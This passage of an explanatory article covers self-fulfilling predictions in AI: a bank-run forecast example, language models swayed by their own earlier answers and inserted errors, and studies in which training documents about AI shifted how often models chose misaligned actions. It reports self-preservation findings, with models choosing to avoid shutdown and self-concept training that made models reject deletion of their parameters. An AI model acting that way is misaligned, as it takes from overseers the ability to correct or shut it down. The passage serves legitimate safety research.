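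A fixed point can also be accurate and harmful. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate if published. The average squared penalty is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent, so those two forecasts score equally well, even though the bank probably survives only with the lower one. Retraining ends at 10 per cent if it starts below 60, and at 90 if it starts above.

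### Earlier answers in a language model's context

A language model's own answers can influence it once they are in its context, the text it reads before producing the next word. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and then asked it a different question. The earlier answer shifted the next one, although the conversation contained no instruction to be consistent.

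Mistakes have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that the more errors experimenters inserted into a model's record of a long task, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. Larger models had the problem too. Because the errors were inserted, they weren't evidence that the model found the task hard, as its own errors could be. One explanation is that the model infers from the errors that a poor player is at work, as in the card game. Another is that it simply copies the pattern it sees.

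A model can recognise an error and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models an incorrect draft solution to a number puzzle and looked only at cases where the model had correctly judged the draft wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they did without a draft.

### Descriptions of AI in the training data

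Training on descriptions of a model can also make them come true. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch, adding invented documents about AI systems that made up about 1 per cent of the text. They then had each model choose between an action its developers would want and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often it chose the misaligned action:

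| Added documents | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |
| AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |

Only the good example carried over to new situations. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the one with no added documents. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for self-fulfilling good behaviour than for self-fulfilling misbehaviour. The documents were about AI systems in general, so the models were fulfilling other people's forecasts.

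*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) comes closer to self-prediction, because its models were trained on first-person statements about what they are. The statements contained no preferences or actions, but models that had learned to identify with their parameters rejected proposals to delete those parameters 45 percentage points more often than before. They mostly became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, so they hadn't become more resistant to change in general.

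Blandfort and Pawar trained models on the models' own records, and the models changed as they learned, so further rounds of training might never settle. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey, cites a proof that this kind of retraining converges if the model's own output is a small enough share of the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that suitably adjusted retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong, if some of the pattern in the data doesn't depend on the model. Neither result implies that retraining converges to a good end point.

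### Which problems trained systems have shown

The padlock game is the clearest case of a trained network treating its own action as evidence about something it couldn't have known, because the experimenters knew both the hidden code and the true chance of success. The language-model experiments show that a model's earlier output affects its later output, but they don't establish that this happens because the model makes a false inference about a hidden fact.

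Oesterheld and colleagues studied scoring rules by calculating which forecasts would score best. In 948 random cases with five outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast was often quite inaccurate. They didn't train a forecaster, so their figures don't show whether training would produce such forecasts.

None of these systems searches for proofs about its own code, so they can't show whether a learned agent would act on the spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem. The slot-machine player that never tried the best arm had a related fault, since its low estimate of that arm kept it from trying the arm and correcting that estimate. But it was a hand-written probability model, and its fault came from misinterpreting its own choices rather than from proving anything about them.
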